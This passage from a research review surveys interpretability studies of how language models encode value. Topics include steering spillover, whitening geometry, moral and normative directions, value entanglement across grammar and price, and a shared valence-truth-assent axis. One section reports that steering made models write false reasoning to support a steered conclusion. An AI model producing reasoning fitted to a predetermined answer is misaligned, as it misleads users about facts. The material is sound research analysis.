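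Researchers usually steer models in their middle layers, where activations also reflect context. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study there with 360 words and 32 scales. They ran prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the activations at layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. Correlations between scores on the resulting directions and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to just over 0.8. They steered by changing the activations only where the rated word appeared in the question and the opening of the answer. Spillover again increased with the cosine similarity between directions, so pushing "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, should make the model more likely to call it soft.

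The spillover was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the scale it was aimed at. The smaller spillover therefore may not mean that larger models keep qualities further apart. For example, if steering made a small model 20 points more likely to answer "beautiful" and 4 points more likely to answer "soft", and the increases for a large model were 2 and 0.4 points, the spillover would be a fifth of the intended effect in both.

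Measuring in percentage points can also hide spillover. If a model already gives "soft" a probability of 99%, even a strong push can add less than one point. In a small Qwen model, many spillovers looked close to zero until Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the change in log-odds, which doesn't shrink near 0% and 100%.

The angles give some evidence that the larger model separates qualities better. Three components captured more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. They would capture about 9% if the directions were all at right angles. However, noisier estimates of the directions in the 70B model would also make them look less alike.

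### When angles fail to predict side effects

Angles predict much less about a model's behaviour over a whole reply. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward behaviours such as conciseness and thoroughness, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%.

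One reason cosine similarity can fail to predict the side effects of steering is that each pair of qualities has a single cosine similarity, but their effects on each other can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs.

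The disagreement with the Kozlowski studies probably comes from what each group measured. The Kozlowski studies measured a choice between "kind" and "cruel" for a single word, which is close to reading the activation directly. Ong and colleagues measured long replies, which depend on many further steps. In their experiment, a single pattern, whether replies were long and elaborate or terse, explained about 64% of the variation in effects. The behaviours they tested also weren't evaluative scales. But they found that a steering direction's low cosine similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering with it was safe.

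### Choosing a geometry where concepts are separate

The studies so far use ordinary angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that nothing in a model's training objective makes these the right ones to use. A language model stores an output vector γ for each token. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation λ with each output vector. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ), so the prediction depends only on these dot products.

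Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the space of output vectors, so they are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every output vector and halve the first entry of every final activation, the dot products between output vectors and activations stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the concept directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Yao and colleagues raise the same problem for angles inside the attention mechanism.

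Ordinary angles may still be informative in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) explains mathematically how next-token training by gradient descent can produce linear, nearly orthogonal representations of concepts, even though the training objective doesn't fix the angles between them.

Park and colleagues choose the geometry by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't be changed into both at once. The researchers then look for an inner product, a generalised dot product, under which separable concepts are at right angles. Their choice is

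⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) records how the entries of the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the cloud of output vectors has the same spread in every direction, and then using ordinary dot products.

Their formula assumes that knowing a random word's value on one separable concept does little to help us predict its value on the other. For example, let each word's vector be a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), where a is how kind the thing is and b is how soft. Before whitening, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a and b are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, whitening puts the directions at right angles. If kind things tend to be soft, with a correlation of 0.5, whitening gives a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the directions appear partly opposed even though the qualities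 are positively correlated. Osgood's finding suggests that many evaluative and descriptive qualities are correlated like this, at least among the words in his surveys.

Whitening worked well for the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested in a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The concepts were mostly grammatical forms, languages and simple relations. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal after whitening, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Adding a male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king". The researchers were surprised that ordinary angles also did fairly well in Llama-2. In Gemma-2B, ordinary angles failed to capture the concepts, but whitening still worked.

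None of the 27 concepts was good–bad. The contrast between common and uncommon words came closest to an evaluative test, but only by accident, because one of its pairs was "bad" and "terrible", which also differ in how negative they are. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises the general problem that one pair of words can differ in several concepts at once.

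### Why whitened right angles are weak evidence

Whitening can also produce right angles where there shouldn't be any. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the method of Park and colleagues' follow-up work to emotion words. Words for joy scored around zero on the sadness direction, as unrelated words would, although we'd expect opposites to score below zero. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts in an untrained network with random weights. So if good–bad and soft–hard are at right angles after whitening, the cause may be the whitening rather than how the model represents them.

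The overlaps that remain after whitening are more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pairs of languages in three models. The paper notes that whitening in a high-dimensional space can by itself make directions look orthogonal, so it concentrates on the pairs that still overlapped. Their overlap followed known similarities between the languages. A similar test for value would check whether the good-bad direction still overlaps with particular descriptive qualities after whitening, and whether people's ratings on those scales correlate.

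Some spillover may also come from how researchers steer, regardless of how the model organises concepts. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues argue that no single flat geometry suits these activations. Ordinary steering often adds a probe's weights to an activation, which can change more than the intended concept. For example, steering the phrase "He is my" from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged, but ordinary steering can raise it as well.

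Their alternative, dual steering, averages the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each token. It moves this average along the probe's direction, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that, of all activations with the desired probe score, this one changes the model's predictions least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions to the new ones. If the predictions can be factored into the target concept and everything else, this activation also changes everything else as little as possible. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, dual steering moved less probability to unrelated outputs. The theorem covers only activations that feed directly into the final probabilities, so it doesn't apply to the middle layers that Kozlowski and Boutyline steered.

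### Is the overlap a defect?

When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between word scores and human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlaps between directions reflect how qualities are related in meaning, and that forcing the directions apart distorts them.

The drop is evidence that whitened directions are worse at predicting people's ratings, but it doesn't show that they are worse at isolating a quality. If people call a puppy soft partly because they like puppies, a softness direction with some value mixed in will match their ratings better than a pure one. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the embeddings vary little. With only ten pairs of opposites per scale, this could magnify noise, which would also lower the correlation.

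Letting related qualities overlap can help a network generalise. If it learns only that an unfamiliar thing is soft, the overlap helps it predict that people would also call the thing gentle or kind. That prediction would be right more often than not, though it would be wrong for quicksand. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that this kind of automatic generalisation is one of the main attractions of spreading concepts over shared numbers.

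The same mechanism can attach value to things that don't deserve it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the text around it. They compared names with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Flowers were closer to the pleasant words than insects were, and European American names were closer to them than African American names were. The second association is a prejudice that the embeddings picked up from the text. An overlap between value and description can therefore accurately reflect how people write and still be a poor guide to what is good.

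Overlap between the good-bad direction and descriptive directions helps when predicting how people will describe a product, but it makes it harder to lower a model's evaluation of winter without changing how cold or soft it rates winter. That edit is still possible because two directions that aren't perpendicular can be read separately. An oblique projection can remove one while preserving the reading of the other, which the standard orthogonal projection would change.

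### Splitting an activation into item, class and combination

Angles between scales compare one word with another. They don't show what changes when the same thing is good in one case and bad in another. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, developed a decomposition that could answer this, though they applied it to grammar. They took words that occur in two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged the activations for each word in each class. They then split each average into four parts:

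M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall average. The item part α(i) is what "walk" has in both classes, relative to other words. The class part β(c) is what all verbs share, relative to nouns. The combination part γ(i, c) is what remains after subtracting these three, which is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. This γ is unrelated to the output vectors above.

The toy meals and films from the start of this report illustrate what the parts would mean for value. If we treat meal and film as items and good and bad as classes, each part has the following share of the total squared length.

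| Part | Shared direction | Concept-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Item: meal or film | 50% | 50% |
| Class: good or bad | 50% | 25% |
| Combination | 0% | 25% |

With a shared direction, goodness adds the same vector to a meal's activation as to a film's, so the combination part is zero. In the concept-bound network, the class part for "good" is (0, 0.5, 0.5), the average of what goodness adds to a meal and to a film. The combination part supplies the difference, which is (0, 0.5, −0.5) for a good meal and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for a good film. Its size therefore measures how much the encoding of goodness depends on what is being judged.

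Houghton and colleagues applied the method to six small language models, using 78 words that serve as both nouns and verbs and 49 nouns that appear as both subjects and objects. To correct for chance differences between contexts, they split the examples in half and counted only what the two halves agreed on. The shares are for the deepest layer, across the six models.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
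|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Combination | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The item and class parts were almost independent. Less than 1% of the item part lay along the class direction, so deleting that direction would barely change the words' identities. The combination part was close to zero before the first layer and grew with depth. It also overlapped with the other two parts much more than expected by chance.

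But deleting the shared class direction didn't remove information about the class, just as deleting the value direction didn't remove value from the concept-bound toy network. After the deletion, a separate probe trained for each word could still tell its uses apart. In the largest Pythia model, these probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 94% accuracy and subjects from objects with 84%, where chance is 50%.

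Some combination structure may come from the networks themselves rather than from the language they learn. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no special combinations. Even on those languages, networks with a nonlinear layer developed a detectable combination part in 45% of runs, though it was usually tiny. Purely linear networks can't do this because they can only add the parts together.

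Value may also be harder to separate from identity than grammar is. The decomposition needs examples of every item in every class. Examples of kind and cruel nurses are easy to find, but good examples of poison are not, because poison is almost always bad. If a thing has a usual value, its good and bad versions share that value, so the method assigns it to the item part. The item part for "poison" could then have a large component along the good–bad direction, and deleting that direction would remove much more than 1% of it.

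## Do moral, practical, aesthetic and economic judgments share one direction?

A kind deed, a sensible precaution, a well-trimmed hedge and a valuable watch are good by different standards. A network could have one good–bad direction for all of them, a separate direction for each, or a shared direction plus a record of which standard applies. Early work on this question looked only at morality, but the direction it found covered more than morality.

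### The "moral direction" in BERT

In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues used a version of BERT that turns a sentence into one vector. They put several dozen verbs, such as "smile", "eat" and "murder", into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the ten vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most, which they called the moral direction because "murder" and "slaughter" were near one end and "welcome" and "smile" near the other.

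The direction's scores matched people's judgments fairly well. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about actions such as stealing money. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants' answers. The direction also scored the more acceptable sentence higher in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios. A direction built from random verbs had at best a moderate correlation with people's answers.

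The choice of verbs therefore matters, and they weren't chosen on moral grounds. An earlier method had selected many of them for their closeness to general lists of pleasant words, including "diamond" and "vacation", and unpleasant words, including "cancer" and "vomit". The ten questions also included "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it recommended to …?", which are about manners and prudence. The 2019 scores, in which negative means good and positive means bad, reflect this mixture.

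| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Greet my guests | −5.3 |
| Kill time | −2.3 |
| Help old people | −1.8 |
| Be moral | −0.6 |
| Lie to a friend | 2.3 |
| Travel to Germany | 3.0 |
| Waste money | 5.3 |
| Eat dirt | 5.4 |
| Steal other's work | 5.5 |
| Kill people | 8.9 |

Eating dirt is unwise rather than immoral, but it scores almost the same as stealing someone's work. Yes-or-no answers can't show whether the direction is specifically moral. Most people would also answer no to "Should I eat dirt?", so a direction for everything one shouldn't do, for any reason, could match their answers just as well.

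*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. The scores still correlated at 0.74–0.86 with the earlier human answers, but the models relied heavily on individual words and misread negation. We'd expect both problems from a direction that mostly follows the tone of words.

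### Comparing morality with other norms

To find out whether a representation inside a model is specific to morality, researchers need to compare moral judgments with other judgments of the same form. Liga and colleagues designed their 227 pairs of phrases for this purpose. The phrases in each pair differ by only one to three tokens, which make one phrase better than the other by a particular standard.

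| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

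The phrases were tested on 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for each prompt was the total probability of 14 positive next words minus the total for 14 negative ones.

A part of the model that affects moral verdicts could respond to moral content, to judgment by any norm, or to the word "morally". If it responds to moral content, it should affect the verdict on mocking a child more than the verdict on breaking a non-moral norm, such as by avoiding a host. If it responds to norms in general, it should affect both verdicts equally. If it responds to the word, it should have no effect when the prompt ends in "is" without "morally".

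The researchers tested attention heads, the units that move information from one token to another. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output on the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. If eₕ is the change from replacing head h, that head's share of the effect is

|eₕ| / Σ|eₖ|,

where the sum runs over every head k in the model. Using a separate set of pairs, they had already picked the ten heads in each model that looked most moral.

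These ten heads had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. Across the models, the ratio of the moral share to the other averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92–1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84–0.96), whereas heads specific to morality would have a ratio well above 1. The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either, because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

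The models' judgments also depend partly on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average shrank the gap between better and worse versions by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other norms. The researchers also tested 400 sentences from ETHICS, which they hadn't written. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

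"Norms in general" is too narrow a description of these heads. Their share was about a fifth larger for norms than for descriptive pairs about things, such as harvests. But when the prompt ended in "is", their share was the same for norms as for extra descriptive pairs about people, such as someone winning or losing a raffle. Those pairs don't judge anyone's conduct, so the heads seem to respond to what happens to people as well as to what people do.

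The evidence is weaker for judgments expressed without evaluative words. When the models chose between the two versions by answering A or B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models, depending on the type of pair.

### Why so many components look moral

Nearly every part of a model can look specific to morality if the comparison is poorly matched. Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs of prompts with neutral pairs, such as one about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In a small Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, because effects on those pairs were 2.25 times as large overall. But the neutral prompts differed in their endings and answer words as well as their topic. When the team compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same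 ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03.

Comparing each head's share of the total effect removes differences in overall size, but a larger share on moral pairs still doesn't show that a head is specific to morality. In the same model, 210 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. But any two sets of prompts spread their effects over the heads a little differently, so heads picked for their large share on one set will tend to have larger shares on similar prompts too.

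A fair test selects heads once on moral pairs and once on other norms, then measures both sets on pairs not used for selection. With "morally" in the prompt, heads picked on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on other norms. Heads picked on other norms had a share 1.01 times as large on those norms as on moral pairs. Both differences are about equally small, so there is no sign of heads specific to morality.

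The wording of prompts can mislead in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In one such set, 91 features looked moral but turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally". Their average strength on moral prompts was 0.150 when the prompts ended in "morally", but 0.007 when they ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally".

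The five annotators also checked the labels, without knowing which standard each pair was supposed to illustrate. They gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Schramowski and colleagues did not compare moral norms with other norms in this way, so their results don't justify calling the BERT direction moral.

### A shared evaluation and a record of the standard

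Knowing which heads take part in the computation doesn't show whether its results lie along one direction. To test that, Liga and colleagues used only the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. They computed the difference between the mean activations for the better and worse phrases and added it to the last token's activation three quarters of the way through the model.

In all 14 models, this raised the verdicts on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases by 40–240% of the usual gap between the better and worse versions. A direction computed from the moral pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72–0.94 with the one computed from the other norms.

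The model prepares its next word at the last token, and in these prompts that word is often a verdict. The shared direction may therefore partly represent "say something positive", or what "good" has in common with "true" and "yes". Either would raise every verdict, even if the model had evaluated each kind of phrase separately. The heads are better evidence that the sharing begins earlier, because they attend more than the average head to the words that differ between the two versions and affect the answer mostly through later layers.

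The models also encode which standard applies. The researchers showed them five examples, then had them complete "[phrase] is a matter of". Depending on the model, the annotators' standard received the highest probability for 81–92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five standards.

This information is present even when the model isn't asked for it. The researchers tested the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters using a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. At the best layer, the estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUC of 0.95–0.99.

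To test whether the models only recognise typical moral topics, such as theft and cruelty, the researchers wrote phrases that differ only in who would suffer the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of cases.

Information about which standard applies has only a small influence on the model's judgment of which version is better. In seven of the eight models, removing the direction for moral words or exchanging it for another standard's direction weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%, and affected the other pairs less or not at all. These figures may understate how much the model uses this information, because the edit changed only one direction in one layer and, as with gender in BERT, there may be other copies.

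The model rates morality, etiquette and hedge trimming on roughly the same scale, and separately represents which of them it is judging. If we push its activations along the shared direction to make it condemn theft more strongly, it should also become harsher about rude guests, ugly hedges and poor harvests.

Adding to the models' activations the difference between the average activations for moral phrases and for phrases about other norms made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it also made them rate every kind of phrase as worse.

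### When moral value affects grammar and price

A model that uses one evaluation for several kinds of value must still apply the right standard to each question. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. The test started with 17 sentences about good and bad deeds, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine.

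One set has four versions of each sentence, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The other adds a background object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor might notice a $25 watch on the nurse's wrist, or a $7,500 one. Each set has 68 sentences, and moral value is almost unrelated to the number of errors or the price. People judged morality and grammar separately in the first set, where their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

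Many models did much worse. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, but 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. The table shows correlations for eight of the models that Cho and colleagues tested. "Moral" is the correlation with people's moral ratings, which should be close to zero, and "correct" is the correlation with people's grammar ratings or the logarithm of the actual price.

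| Model | Grammar ratings: moral | Grammar ratings: correct | Economic ratings: moral | Economic ratings: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
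| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A model can confuse one pair of standards and not another. GPT-5.4 nano rated grammar almost as people do, but moral value strongly affected its economic ratings. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern. The number of parameters didn't predict either kind of confusion, but models from the same family tended to resemble each other. Liga and colleagues also included Qwen2.5-7B among the 14 models they tested, so it can usually identify the relevant standard when asked, at least for their five standards, but other standards evidently still affect its ratings.

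The grammar results are more convincing than the economic ones. Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the correct answers instead of asking people to rate the sentences' economic value. The models had to rate each sentence on a scale from about $0 to over $1,000,000, which puts a $25 watch and a $7,500 watch both near the bottom. A person might also be unsure whether to rate the watch or the kidney donation.

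The influence ran mostly from morality to the other ratings. The models' moral ratings hardly changed with grammar or price, and correlated with people's at 0.91–0.99. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgment more. The choice of sentences may also contribute. If there is one shared good–bad scale, selling fake cancer medicine probably lowers a sentence's score much more than a missing verb does, so morality would affect grammar ratings far more than the reverse.

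The researchers found similar overlaps in the activations. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value, using 48 good and 48 bad deeds for the moral one, and measured how far the test sentences lay along each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical readings peaked at 0.75 across layers. The correlation between the moral and economic readings was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one. A single good–bad direction shared by all three kinds of value wouldn't explain that change of sign.

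One experiment tested whether the moral direction d affects other ratings by reversing each activation's component along d, replacing h with h − 2(h · d)d. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. The model's grammar ratings also improved, but its ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change.

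The improvement is good evidence that moral value interferes with the other ratings, but it's surprising that reversing moral value helps. Suppose the economic rating is p + m, where p depends on price and m on moral value. Reversing m gives p − m, which correlates with price no better than p + m does, because price and moral value are almost unrelated in these sentences.

The edit must therefore have cancelled much of m instead of reversing it. That would happen if about half of the moral influence reached the answer through routes the edit didn't change. Those routes would also help explain why ordinary ablation had no reliable effect even on moral ratings.

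### Distinct moral foundations with a common part

The same question arises within morality. In psychology, moral foundations theory divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces all of them to harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of these five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for about 200 scenarios per foundation and subtracted the average for the other foundations or for breaches of social convention.

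In all seven models without instruction training, each direction separated Reddit posts about its foundation from posts about social norms. Some separations may have been slight, since the researchers report only that every AUC was above 0.55. Steering along a direction also shifted the models' answers to the matching part of a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent several irreducible kinds of morality, and they see this as support for moral foundations theory over the harm-based account.

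Their method can't settle that dispute, though, because it subtracts whatever the foundations have in common. Suppose the average activation for foundation i is c + uᵢ, where c is common to all the foundations and uᵢ is specific to one. Subtracting the average of the other foundations gives

(c + uᵢ) − (c + average of the other u's) = uᵢ − average of the other u's.

The common part c disappears, however large it is. If the five resulting directions are equally long, their average cosine similarity is −0.25 whatever the network encodes. Subtracting breaches of social convention keeps the difference between morality and convention but removes any general badness that immoral and rude behaviour share.

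In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a method that keeps the common part. The study trained a probe for each of the five foundations plus liberty to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences with similar length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, a small model, the six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26. Six directions for non-moral concepts, including sentiment, grammar and tense, averaged 0.013.

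The matched neutral sentences are essential because using the same neutral sentences for every concept can make unrelated concepts look similar. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with the same pool of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53. To see why, suppose a and b represent two unrelated concepts and s is the shared neutral average, where all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The concepts' directions are a − s and b − s. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2.

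With proper matching, a similarity of 0.26 means the foundations are distinct but partly overlap. For example, if care is (0.51, 0.86, 0) and loyalty is (0.51, 0, 0.86), their cosine similarity is 0.26. The probe (1, 0, 0) responds equally to both, so it detects morality in general, while (0, 1, −1) tells them apart. The shared part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length and the specific part for 74%.

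It's still unclear what the common part represents. It may reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones and Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare the foundations with emotional but non-moral topics. The probes also separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good deeds from bad ones, so the common part could represent moral subject matter without any evaluation.

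This also explains why the foundation directions overlap so much less than those of Liga and colleagues, which had similarities of 0.72–0.94. Some of the gap comes from different models and ways of finding directions, but the subtractions also differ. Comparing comforting a child with mocking one cancels most of the subject matter and leaves the evaluation. Comparing betrayal with cruelty cancels most of the evaluation, since both are bad, and leaves the subject matter. Studies that compare good acts with bad ones will therefore tend to find one shared direction where studies that compare different kinds of bad acts find several, even in the same network.

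## Is "good" represented apart from "true" and "yes"?

Much of the evidence for a shared good–bad direction comes from models' verdicts, and a favourable verdict usually also expresses assent, which is agreement with a statement whatever it is about. A model assents when it supports a policy, calls a claim true or answers "yes". A direction found from such answers might encode value, truth or assent. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models judge what is good and what is true along a single axis.

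### An axis from support and opposition

Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version of the task it answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it rated each statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

To find the axis, the researchers used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. At each layer, they computed the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) of the activations at the last token before the answer. The components from the two versions were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.761. At that layer, the component accounted for 26.3% of the variance. Its values correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892, and no other component had a correlation above 0.3.

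Steering along this axis made the model more supportive of the statements. It also made the model more likely to call news headlines positive. The answer choices for the headlines were M and N, so the axis is more than a preference for the letter A.

Lu and colleagues then compared the axis with a valence axis and a truth axis, each the first principal component from a separate task. In the valence task, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. In the truth task, it judged 100 statements, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", right or wrong. Readings along the original axis had a correlation of 0.964 with those along the valence axis in the valence task, and 0.995 with those along the truth axis in the truth task. The researchers therefore named the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis.

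These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. The direct similarity between the axes, which is roughly their cosine similarity, was only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. If c is the cosine similarity between a task's first principal component and another axis, the correlation between their readings in that task is

r = c √(V₁ / V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the activations along the first component and V₂ is the variance along the other axis. V₁ is by definition the largest variance in any direction, so r is at least as large as c. For valence, the correlation rises from 0.556 to 0.964 if V₁ is three times V₂.

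The same gap appears in all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Valence: readings | Valence: axes | Truth: readings | Truth: axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
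| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |

### "Correct" or "incorrect", "apple" or "banana"

In the most relevant control, the model chose between two words with no statement to judge. The prompt was a row of X's followed by a question such as "correct or incorrect?" Steering along the axis shifted the choice between positive and negative words, with an effect of 0.795. For 20 neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", the effect was 0.03 and not statistically significant.

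Each pair appeared in both orders, so a push toward the first option would cancel out. The effect on valenced pairs must therefore come from the words themselves. The neutral result is an average, though, so individual pairs could have shifted in opposite directions.

The control is good evidence that the axis affects more than "yes" and "no", but it doesn't isolate value. The 80 valenced pairs include "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose". About 40% of the negative words have a negative prefix, as in "invalid" and "unhealthy". A direction for affirmation could favour "valid" over "invalid" without encoding value. Separate results for pairs such as "happy" and "sad" would be more informative.

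### Arguments for false conclusions

Steering along the axis can also make a model argue for something false. Lu and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, and steered them toward or away from the correct answer. When Qwen2.5-32B was steered toward agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the statement was right. When Qwen2.5-14B was asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed their differences if steered toward "no" and their shared classification if steered toward "yes".

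The researchers call false reasoning that fits its conclusion a coherent hallucination. In their statistical model, full steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 for alphabetical order and 19 for general facts, compared with no steering. Sometimes the reasoning stayed correct and only the answer changed. At one steering strength, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that "house" comes before "ice" but still answered "right".

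The steering pushes the model toward agreement rather than falsehood. Qwen2.5-7B made the mistake about "ice" and "house" without steering, and steering it toward "wrong" corrected its answer.

In open-ended arguments about controversial statements, 66.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's responses were still sound at full steering toward opposition, but only 36.7% at full steering toward support. This difference may arise because the statements included some that nobody can soundly support, such as claims about a flat Earth and the influence of star signs.

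The steering tests on value statements and headlines used all eight models, as did the reasoning test on general facts. The alphabetical reasoning test was limited to models with at least 80% accuracy without steering. Only the four larger Qwen2.5 models met that threshold, so the alphabetical result comes from a single model family.

### Value and truth could share only assent

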